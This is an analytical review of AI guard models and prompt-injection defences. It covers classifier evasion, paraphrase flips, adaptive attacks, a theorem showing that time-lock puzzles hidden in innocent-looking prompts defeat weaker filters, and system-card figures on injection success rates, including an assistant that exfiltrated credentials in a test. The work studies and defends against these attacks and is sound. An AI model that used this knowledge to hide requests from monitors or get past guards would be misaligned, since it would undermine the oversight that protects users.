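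*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. ProtectAI's detector scored a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, but the JailbreakBench prompts are plain harmful requests, and ProtectAI built the detector to find injections. Fomin likewise found that the detector caught none of the harmful requests in his collection. It also caught only 8% of injections in outside content, which is a more serious failure because detecting those is closer to its intended use.

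Guards also do poorly on unfamiliar formats. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guards on trajectories (records of an AI agent's tool calls and results over many steps), and general models clearly outperformed the existing guards. The paper suggests this is partly because developers had trained those guards mainly on single prompts and short conversations.

This problem can also be addressed without a larger model. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.6 billion parameters, which its developers tested on three benchmarks with formats it had not seen, including agent trajectories and written policies. Its F1 averaged 45 points higher than that of the Qwen3Guard version of the same size, and on the agent benchmark it came close to GPT-5.2. Two guards with 4 billion parameters did well on one kind of benchmark but not on others. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that many apparent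 limits of small models come from gaps in their training.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between known and novel attacks alongside the benchmark score. Young's figures show that this works only if both sets contain the same proportion of harmless items or the comparison excludes them.

### When the wording changes and the meaning does not

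*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how much a guard's verdict depends on phrasing. The study tested three families of guards in two sizes each. A small language model answered prompts from a public collection about toxic language, reworded its answers, and discarded rewordings that it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards then scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). An answer counted as a flip if at least one rewording scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original.

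The table shows flips for answers that originally scored at most 0.25 ("clearly unsafe") or at least 0.75 ("clearly safe"). The averages also include the ambiguous answers in between and weight the three ranges equally.

| | Clearly unsafe answers that flipped | Clearly safe answers that flipped | Average flip rate | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50% | 0.3% | 45% | 25% |
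| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75% | 0.8% | 51% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 0.1% | 28% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 36% | 0.8% | 28% | 15% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 39% | 0.6% | 30% | 16% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53% | 0.5% | 35% | 7% |

Almost all clearly safe answers were still classified as safe in every version. But between a third and three quarters of the clearly unsafe answers had at least one version classified as safe. These errors help attackers.

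The study reworded a model's answers, not attacks, so these figures are not evasion rates. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers fell into the clearly unsafe range. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close in meaning. In one of their examples, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised the score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a higher score may be reasonable.

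A smaller test with handwritten sentences avoids this problem. Pinneri and Louizos swapped one polite refusal for others and scored each with the larger Llama Guard. The guard nearly always rated "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" as safe, with an average score of 0.98, but for at least one user prompt it scored this refusal 0.96 lower than the original, rating it clearly unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos also developed a training method to reduce flips, which needs no human labels. For each group of *n* rewordings, it chooses a single target score *p̂* and trains the guard to bring each version's score *p_i* close to the target by minimising the average distance

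*L* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p_i* − *p̂*|.

Using the mean score as the training target greatly reduced the number of flips, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target based on how the scores are spread. If most are low and a few are much higher, they use the 25th percentile. If most are high and a few are much lower, they use the 75th, and if the scores are fairly evenly spread, they use the 40th. For example, if five rewordings score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, the mean is 0.37 but the target is 0.12, which trains the guard to treat the two high scores as mistakes.

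The average flip rate fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on a separate test with human labels rose by one to three points for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth. The gains partly carried over to four styles not used in training, such as legal language and mock Shakespeare. In these styles, flips among clearly unsafe answers fell for every guard, from 85% to 27% for the smaller Llama Guard. But clearly safe answers flipped more often for three of the guards, so developers should check for false alarms after training. Pinneri and Louizos did not test the trained guards against deliberate attacks.

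### Whether smaller guards are easier to evade

Few tests compare guards that differ only in size. Young notes that the smaller Llama Guard and the smaller ShieldGemma were more accurate than the larger versions. However, the smaller Llama Guard flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one 3%, so the smaller one flags prompts much more readily. The two ShieldGemma versions flagged harmless prompts at closer rates, and the smaller one still caught more harmful prompts. In the paraphrase study, the smaller version of each guard had a slightly higher average flip rate before training. After training, the smallest ShieldGemma had the lowest rate of all six guards.

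In Biswas's study, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 missed about four times as many of the planted scams and misinformation as the larger version. But the larger version flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, compared with 2.7% for the smaller. When Biswas raised the larger version's threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless documents, its miss rate on the scams and misinformation rose from 22% to 68%, and it missed 96% of the planted instructions that had no harmful wording.

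AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it gives a better comparison. The larger version was better at detecting harmful text, scoring 0.89 on the scams and misinformation against 0.69 for the smaller version. On misplaced instructions without harmful wording, they scored 0.63 and 0.59, not far above guessing.

Biswas also tested a general model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, as a judge. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on the instructions without harmful wording, but missed 81% of them at the threshold he had set on standalone prompts. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents at that threshold, so there was room to lower it and catch more attacks, which makes the judge's failure easier to fix than Prompt Guard's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the judge is also a different kind of model with different training.

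*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner experiment, though not on commercial guard models. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers in the same way at many sizes, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, using 20,000 examples for each task. They then ran automated attacks on items the classifiers had judged correctly. When classifiers judged whether film reviews were positive, the attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, they succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one. Even the smallest spam classifier was 98% accurate on ordinary email, so ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how well a classifier would resist attack.

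When Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that had worked, larger models learned more from each example but needed more computation overall. Attack success still rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models trained this way might eventually take less computation to defend than to attack.

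*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no steady benefit from size in reward models, a related kind of model that scores the quality of a model's answers. It tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which was known to have been trained against attacks. The middle size was generally the hardest to fool, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew.

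When a general model is used as a guard, the screening prompt may matter as much as the number of parameters. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four prompts for the same job, and the share of injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection, so it would be useless in practice.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Most of these evasion rates come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack that fails. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett et al., 2025) tested six guard systems and reported evasion rates of up to 100%. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

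Biswas measured the difference on two of his detectors, using 91 injections before and after an automated process had adapted them.

| | Missed, fixed attacks | Missed, adapted attacks | Adapted attacks that passed and worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 59% | 99% | 15% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 65% | 87% | 16% |

For the last column, Biswas gave the adapted injections to Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters as the main model. Adaptation made many of them less effective. The original 91 redirected this model 38% of the time, while the versions adapted for Prompt Guard did so 15% of the time and those adapted for ProtectAI's detector 20% of the time.

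In a separate test on about 210 unadapted injections, 23% got past Prompt Guard and worked on the same model. For ProtectAI's detector, the figure was 29%. The sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but adaptation apparently raised the miss rate without making more attacks succeed. The miss rate alone would therefore overstate the damage from this attack. Testing only fixed attacks, however, would make the detector look better than it is. Biswas's process selected only for low detector scores, and he points out that a stronger attack would do better, so 15% and 16% are lower bounds.

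With no other defence, about 40% of the fixed injection attacks worked on the 3-billion- or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and those the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. The two larger detectors therefore let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked, and the smallest let through 97% or 98%. Both Qwen models are small and old by current standards, so the success rate may be different for a newer assistant.

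### Five kinds of failure and their remedies

Developers can't tell from an evasion rate what to fix, so the table groups the failures by what appears in testing and lists what to try first for each.

| Failure | Sign in testing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | Verdicts change when testers reword an item, or the guard catches fewer attacks from a new collection | Train on groups of rewordings and on examples from the application |
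| Text longer than the window | The guard catches an attack in a short text but misses it near the end of a long one | Scan overlapping segments that cover the whole text |
| Reliance on surface features | The guard flags harmless text with alarming words and passes attacks in ordinary ones | Train on similar wording in both attacks and harmless text |
| Text that the main model normalises and the guard does not | The score changes when testers convert the text to a standard form | Convert the text once and give both models the result |
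| A guard that obeys the text it should judge | The reply is not a verdict, or the verdict changes when the text addresses the guard | Accept only a fixed set of verdicts, and add a classifier that can't follow instructions |

The longest document with a planted instruction in Biswas's test had 206 tokens, well within Prompt Guard 2's window of 512, so the window did not cause the misses he found. The test therefore did not measure misses caused by longer text, and a developer who screens whole web pages without splitting them should expect further misses.

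Biswas tested whether detectors rely on surface features by scoring instructions with harmful and harmless wording, each alone and inside a document. A detector that recognised injections would give instructions higher scores inside documents, where they don't belong. The larger Prompt Guard's scores depended mainly on harmful wording, and were near zero in both settings for instructions without it. ProtectAI's detector gave the harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside a document. Meaningless text of the same length did not lower the score, so the added length does not explain the drop.

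The same detectors also raised false alarms on a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of these prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 19%, and the smaller one 13%. Biswas recommends training detectors to recognise that an instruction is out of place, whether or not it sounds harmful.

A mismatch in normalisation occurs when the main model interprets an unusual spelling or character as an ordinary word but the guard does not. Spammers exploited a similar weakness by disguising telltale words. Biswas and Young did not measure the rate of this failure separately. Converting text to a standard form fixes only the variations that the developer's software handles. It can also damage legitimate content, such as names in other alphabets, so developers need to test it on harmless text too.

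Young found a conspicuous form of the last failure, in which a guard answers a prompt instead of judging it. When Granite Guardian 3.2 received a request for a sample fake news article, it wrote one. Young puts the rate of such replies at 11.1% for that guard and 13.6% for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. These figures come from an automated search for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand. Young warns that the guard itself becomes a source of harmful content, but that would happen only if the application showed the guard's reply to someone, which it has no need to do. The more likely danger is that the software doesn't find "unsafe" in the reply and lets the prompt through, so it should treat anything other than a clear "safe" as a flag.

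Text addressed to a guard model can change its verdict even when its output format is fixed. Biswas read only the probabilities that his Qwen judge gave to "yes" and "no", but when he added text addressed to the judge to about 210 attacks, its miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same text lowered the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard from 56% to 4% and that of ProtectAI's detector from 68% to 19%. Those two are encoders, which cannot follow instructions, and they classified the added text as a sign of an attack. Running an encoder beside a generative guard could therefore catch many attempts to instruct the guard, at least until attackers learn to word them less conspicuously.

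## Why a guard with less computing power has limits

Better training data and overlapping segments can fix many of these failures without making the guard larger. Some attacks might still get past a small guard, however well trained, because it uses less computation on each input than the main model does. Cryptographers have proved a version of this claim, but the proof's assumptions matter when choosing a guard.

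### Too little ability or too little time

A capability gap exists when the main model understands something that the guard can't. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 may let through an instruction in Thai because its base model had no multilingual training. A compute gap exists when the guard could work the content out but doesn't get enough time or computation. Someone who can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper can't do it in one second. A guard that must answer with a single token has a similar problem when working out what a passage means takes several steps of reasoning.

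To tell whether a guard missed an attack because it lacked computing power, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking whether the same guard would catch the attack if it had unlimited time. If it would, the developer can close the gap by paying for more computation. If it wouldn't, the developer needs to train the guard differently or use another one.

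Developers can approximate this test by taking a guard that can answer with or without reasoning, such as Granite Guardian 4.1, and running it in both modes on the attacks it missed. Comparing a small guard with a larger reasoning model doesn't settle the question, because the larger model is also more capable. An encoder such as Prompt Guard does a fixed amount of computation on a given text, so developers can't give it more time.

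A guard can also fail the test because it lacks information. If it can't see whether the user or a web page wrote a request, even unlimited time won't help. The planted instructions in Biswas's tests were in short documents that take little work to read, so lack of time probably explains few of the misses in those tests.

### The theorem

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied a filter that checks prompts before they reach a model. Its developers may train it on real data and test prompts on the model, but the filter cannot access the model's internals when it runs. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it cannot simply reject everything. Their theorem has three further premises.

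One condition for these limits is that innocent prompts are varied enough. Ball and colleagues measure variety as entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a prompt. A service that accepts only 64 fixed requests, all equally common, has an entropy of 6 bits (2⁶ = 64), and its filter could compare each prompt with a list. Free-form chat has far more entropy, and no list could cover all its innocent prompts.

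Another premise is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a fixed amount of sequential work to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the version used in the proof in 1996. The maker multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver has to square *r* a total of *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The solution is

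*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand processors are no faster than one. The maker has a shortcut because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can first reduce the exponent to *e* = 2^*t* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then compute *r*^*e* mod *n*. Suppose *p* is 7 and *q* is 11, so *n* is 77, and that *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker computes *e* = 1,024 mod 60 = 4 and gets 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from *n*, whereas 77 is easy to factor.

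Cryptographers have not proved that solvers can't find a shortcut of their own, but decades of experience suggest they can't. A large enough quantum computer could break this version of the puzzle. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles.

The last premise is that the filter runs much faster than the model. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the model has a running time of *t* and the filter has a running time of *t*^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *t* is a trillion steps and ε is one half, the filter gets a million steps.

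Under these premises, Ball and colleagues prove that there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that the model acts on the prompts but the filter cannot distinguish them from innocent ones. The filter therefore flags both kinds at nearly the same rate, whatever its threshold. If it flags 1% of innocent prompts, it misses about 99% of these harmful ones.

The proof adds a special routine to an ordinary language model. On innocent prompts, the altered model almost always behaves exactly like the original. A harmful request is locked in a time-lock puzzle, which is hidden in a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The puzzle can be hidden this way only because innocent prompts vary so much. The altered model finds the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. The filter would have to find and solve the puzzle too in order to detect the request, and it doesn't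 have enough time.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem proves that a troublesome model can exist, but ordinary assistants don't contain the routine that the proof adds. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived. In the conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they reply that an outside body may impose a filter without seeing inside the models it covers. Such a filter has to work on every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator, but a company choosing a guard for an assistant it already runs only needs the guard to work with that assistant.

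They also reply that weaknesses that looked artificial on paper have later caused real losses. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that many people dismissed as theoretical until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. There is also some direct evidence for language models. Fairoze and colleagues found that the compute gap matters in deployed systems. They also found that a reasoning model used as a filter caught the inputs that exploit the gap, but at 3 to 70 times the latency. They acknowledge that their work has no formal connection to the construction in the proof, so it supports the general idea of a compute gap more than the theorem itself.

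A buyer also can't use the theorem to work out how small a guard is too small, because Ball and colleagues prove that a suitable ε exists but don't give its value. If a model takes a trillion steps, a guard that takes a hundredth as many still takes 10 billion, which is about *t*^0.83. Whether the theorem covers that guard depends on the unknown ε. The conference version mentions Llama Guard 4 as an example of a guard much smaller than the models it might protect, but the theorem can't be used to show that its 12 billion parameters are too few for any particular model.

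The premise about speed concerns steps that must happen one after another. Written reasoning adds such steps, while extra parameters mostly add arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. If a developer has found a compute gap, letting the guard reason in writing is therefore likely to help more than switching to a larger guard that still gives a one-word answer.

The proof also doesn't establish how often such prompts occur. They don't arise by accident, so their frequency depends on what attackers can do and, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model of spam, on whether evasion is worth the effort. In the experiment Ball and colleagues offer as support, an older Llama Guard let through 34% of 1,097 published jailbreaks. But those prompts contained no puzzles, so the misses look like the ordinary failures that Young and others measured.

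Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters more computation by allowing them more queries to real models. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit. They used keywords to decide which outputs were harmful, so a harmless answer that mentions an attack could be counted as harmful. The filters also relied heavily on keywords and simple patterns, so the plateau may be specific to those filters.

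The theorem on prompts covers only filters that are outside the model and much faster than it, so Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is too broad in concluding that the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. In the same article, Greg Gluch, who co-wrote the paper, says the work started with a narrower question, whether people can align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside. The answer is no for a filter that has to work on every possible model.

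### An earlier argument that applies to guards of any size

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge content by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Prompts and answers can contain programs, so no filter can judge all of them correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where text and memory are limited. It would also apply to a guard as large as the main model, so it is no reason to prefer a larger one.

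Glukhov and colleagues' second argument concerns filters that read only the model's output. Suppose a user can get the model to disguise its answer and knows how to reverse the disguise. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a harmful one in disguise. A filter without the method for reversing the disguise can't rule this out, so it would have to block everything to be certain. The argument holds only if the model can apply the disguise accurately. They also note that it doesn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together.

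They add that a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A guard that sees one conversation at a time lacks the information to detect this, however much computing power it has. For such problems, they recommend ordinary security measures like monitoring users and limiting what untrusted content can reach.

### Which defences avoid the theorem

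Refusing anything the guard can't read doesn't avoid the theorem, because the prompts in the proof read like innocent ones. It can still help in practice. Unless the model has a special routine, text that takes a lot of work to interpret will often look unusual, and a guard may detect that without working out what the text means. Fairoze and colleagues object that such text also occurs in legitimate work and that attackers can vary its form without limit. The harm from refusing therefore depends on the application. Web pages about walking routes seldom contain unreadable text, but a programming assistant handles it routinely.

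A stricter version accepts only inputs from a pre-approved list. The theorem doesn't apply to this version, because innocent prompts are no longer varied. But Glukhov and colleagues note that it turns the model into something like a large lookup table. They see more promise in strict rules about form for models that operate tools, because tool use needs less variety than conversation.

A filter could rewrite a suspicious prompt and pass on the new version instead of rejecting it. Ball and colleagues extend their result to this case, using research on watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text that survive some editing. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, a hidden request can survive it too. No known watermark survives every edit, so the result doesn't cover sufficiently drastic rewriting, but such rewriting may also destroy details the user needs.

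Filtering the model's output avoids the theorem on prompts, since a hidden request does no harm until the model answers or acts. But Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for outputs, which covers filters that read the prompt and the answer together, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model that meets the theorem's conditions, they construct a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the filter nor the model has access to it. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

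The theorem on output filters is even further from everyday screening than the one on prompts, because both the model and the measure of harm are specially constructed. Ball and colleagues also say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is often easy to spot in a proposed action, such as sending an email that nobody asked for, even if the attacker hid the instruction well. Checking outputs is much less reliable for advice or plans whose harm appears only later.

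A guard that does as much work as the main model doesn't meet the premise about speed. In the conference version, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the main model's, along with access to its internals. Their proof shows that outside filters with much less computing power fail on some model, but it doesn't show that a filter with equal resources would succeed. The 2025 version objects that developers could use such a powerful filter in place of the main model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Neither objection rules out using such a filter against prompt injection. The developer already trusts the main model enough to give it tools, and a second copy that has no tools and can only return a verdict adds little danger.

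The larger objection is that, at the prices given earlier, screening every tool result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 15 times as much as using Llama Guard 4. If Sonnet screens only suspicious items, the theorem's premise applies again, because a cheaper filter has to decide which items are suspicious.

Giving the filter more computing power also fails if someone has built the model to cooperate with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove that when the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't detect the harmful prompts. This matters to a developer who downloads a model from an untrusted source, but not to one whose model follows a planted instruction without having been built to help the attacker.

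The argument for these limits assumes that the filter is outside the main model, which isn't true of a probe that reads the main model's activations. The main model has to work out a hidden instruction before it can follow it, so the probe can check for signs of the instruction afterwards, with little extra computation. But a probe that checks only once, at the end of the prompt, runs too early if the model works out the instruction only while writing its reasoning. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis, and warn that it could be hard to guarantee that these methods detect harmful behaviour reliably.

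## Using the main model as its own guard

If a small guard might not understand every attack, a developer can use the main model instead. The developer can train it to ignore planted instructions without adding a classifier, ask it or a second copy to judge the content, or attach a probe that reads its activations while it works. All three methods avoid the capability gap between a small guard and the main model, because a model that understands an instruction well enough to obey it should also be able to recognise it. Whether it does so in practice depends on the method.

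### Training the main model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions until it learns to carry on with the user's task. The training adds no delay or cost to individual requests.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a single injection against Claude Opus 4.7, one of the company's larger models, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. An attacker with 100 adaptive attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports much higher success rates against that earlier model, at 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Those figures also come from a Gray Swan benchmark, though the two tests may not be identical.

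A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates for repeated attempts are lower, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. Even a rate of 0.1% can produce victims, because an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets a new attempt with every assistant that reads it.

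Anthropic has since retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7 because its models scored at or near the best possible result. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model, gives results on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers, including Anthropic. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that people found in a competition and that tended to work on more than one model. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so this difference didn't favour Claude. However, Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison itself.

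A model's resistance to attack depends on more than its size or capability. Attacks on the less capable versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time, more often than attacks on Sol. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. It was less resistant than the larger Claude models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical interface.

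A model can resist a planted instruction only if something indicates that the instruction didn't come from the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by tricking a colleague into giving a malicious prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The prompt included routine steps and an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic points out that a classifier would also have found nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on which files the assistant could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

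A model that resists injections may still help a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. But in coding and computer-use tests, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic evaluated.

### What a separate classifier adds

The system card for Opus 5 gives attack success rates with and without added safeguards, so readers can estimate how much the safeguards contribute. In coding and computer use, the safeguard was a classifier that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic calls it a prompt injection probe, though it may not be an activation probe. The browser tests used auto mode, which adds another classifier to block dangerous actions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

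| | Coding: alone / with safeguard | Computer use: alone / with safeguard | Browser: alone / with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |

In the coding tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The rates for Opus 5 therefore represent about 45 successes without the classifier and 14 with it, a reduction of about two-thirds. The reduction was 70% for Opus 4.8 but only 9% for Mythos 5, which could easily be chance. The classifier was less effective in computer use, where it reduced successes against Opus 4.8 by 28%. All the successes against Opus 5 in computer use came from one of the 14 scenarios,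 so a percentage reduction would be too uncertain to report.

The models' own resistance varied far more between settings. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in a browser. In the browser, attacks on Sonnet 5, a less capable model, succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. A developer who tested Mythos 5 only on coding and then gave it a browser would have badly underestimated the risk. Reasoning didn't help consistently. When Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

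Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate in coding fell by 92%, so better training seems to have helped more there than the classifier did. Part of that fall may come from the test, because the attacker had learned its attacks on an earlier set of models. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacks would suit it better than Opus 5. But the rate fell just as much in computer use, where Anthropic mentions no such transfer, so most of the improvement is probably real. In the browser, the safeguards helped more than training did, since they cut the attack success rate to 0.08% or less even for the two weakest models.

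Auto mode could still miss some attacks, even though none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. A system that failed in 2% of scenarios would have about a 7% chance of passing all 129 (0.98¹²⁹).

How much a classifier helps also depends on how good it is. Anthropic had earlier tested its Chrome browser extension with an older and a newer set of safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rates were 12.0%, 11.1% and 2.4%. The old safeguards barely lowered these rates, but Haiku with the new safeguards was safer than Opus with none.

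Success rates from different system cards are hard to compare because both the attacks and the models change. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment in early 2026. In the coding tests above, 7% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded, presumably because the attacks had improved. Other developers publish less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers injections in only one setting, using attacks OpenAI already knew about.

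### Asking the model for a verdict

Training alone doesn't make the model flag planted instructions. If the model silently ignores one, the system may have nothing to log, and if the model follows it, nothing raises an alarm. A developer who wants a decision that software can act on has to ask the model for one.

The simplest method is to add the question to the main model's existing context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next word. In the walking-route example, the context contains the user's request, the descriptions of the contacts and email tools, and the web page with the planted sentences. If those sentences have already led the model to treat sending the contacts as part of its task, it will probably answer that nothing is wrong. It may even have sent the email before it gets the question.

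A second copy of the model can screen the page in a fresh context that contains only a screening instruction and the page, labelled as material to judge. The copy has no task for the planted sentences to redirect and no tools to misuse, so an attacker can at most change the verdict. It also lacks the user's request unless the developer includes it. Screening in a fresh context takes more compute than asking a question in the existing one, because the copy has to process the whole page again, while the question adds only a few tokens.

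Biswas's tests suggest that a model given a fresh context can recognise injections that it might obey while working on a task. His Qwen2.5 judge usually gave documents with injections higher scores than harmless ones, but in another test, many injections diverted a Qwen2.5 model from its task. The tests used different attacks, so they don't prove that the judge would recognise the same instructions it obeys.

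Biswas's and Fomin's results showed that a developer who uses such a judge has to set its threshold using documents like those it will screen, and has to test different wordings of the question.

The main argument for using a copy of the main model as the judge is that it can understand whatever the main model can. For example, if the main model can read Thai or follow a complicated document, so can the copy. If both reason at the same length, there is also no compute gap between them. The developer can also give the copy the user's request and the earlier conversation, which many small guards couldn't process.

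Screening every tool result with a copy of the main model is expensive, though, because it doubles the input cost of that content. A small general model can be far cheaper. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that price, it could screen the million tool results a day in the earlier example for about $205, one-thirtieth of the cost of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about half that of Llama Guard 4. Anthropic says that the classifier inspecting tool results can be a small, fast model and needn't be the one doing the reasoning.

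Self-guarding also makes updates harder. Anthropic could improve the safeguards on its browser extension without changing Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. But when the main model is the judge and rewriting the screening prompt isn't enough, the developer has to retrain or replace the model that does the user's work. Upgrading the main model also changes the judge, so the developer has to test it and set its threshold again.

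The most disputed objection is that text which misleads the main model may also mislead its copy. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, McCauley and Schulz (2025) found that one attack can compromise both the judge and the main model when they are the same type of language model. Lakera, which like HiddenLayer sells security products, goes further, saying that no language model should enforce a security rule. It recommends purpose-built classifiers that can't follow instructions and that always give the same text the same verdict, with language models on top to handle custom policies. It also warns that a judge's failures are easy to overlook, because a missed attack looks like normal activity in the logs.

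Lakera's concern about shared weaknesses is reasonable. In Biswas's tests, text addressed to the Qwen judge made it miss more attacks, while the same text made two encoders catch more. But Lakera's other points don't favour purpose-built classifiers as clearly. Consistent verdicts make a classifier easier to test, but they also let an attacker reuse any text that has passed once. Neither kind of guard gives any sign when it misses an attack. Purpose-built detectors also missed nearly all the injections that Biswas adapted to them.

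### When both checks fail on the same attacks

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose one check misses a share *a* of attacks and the other misses a share *b*. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

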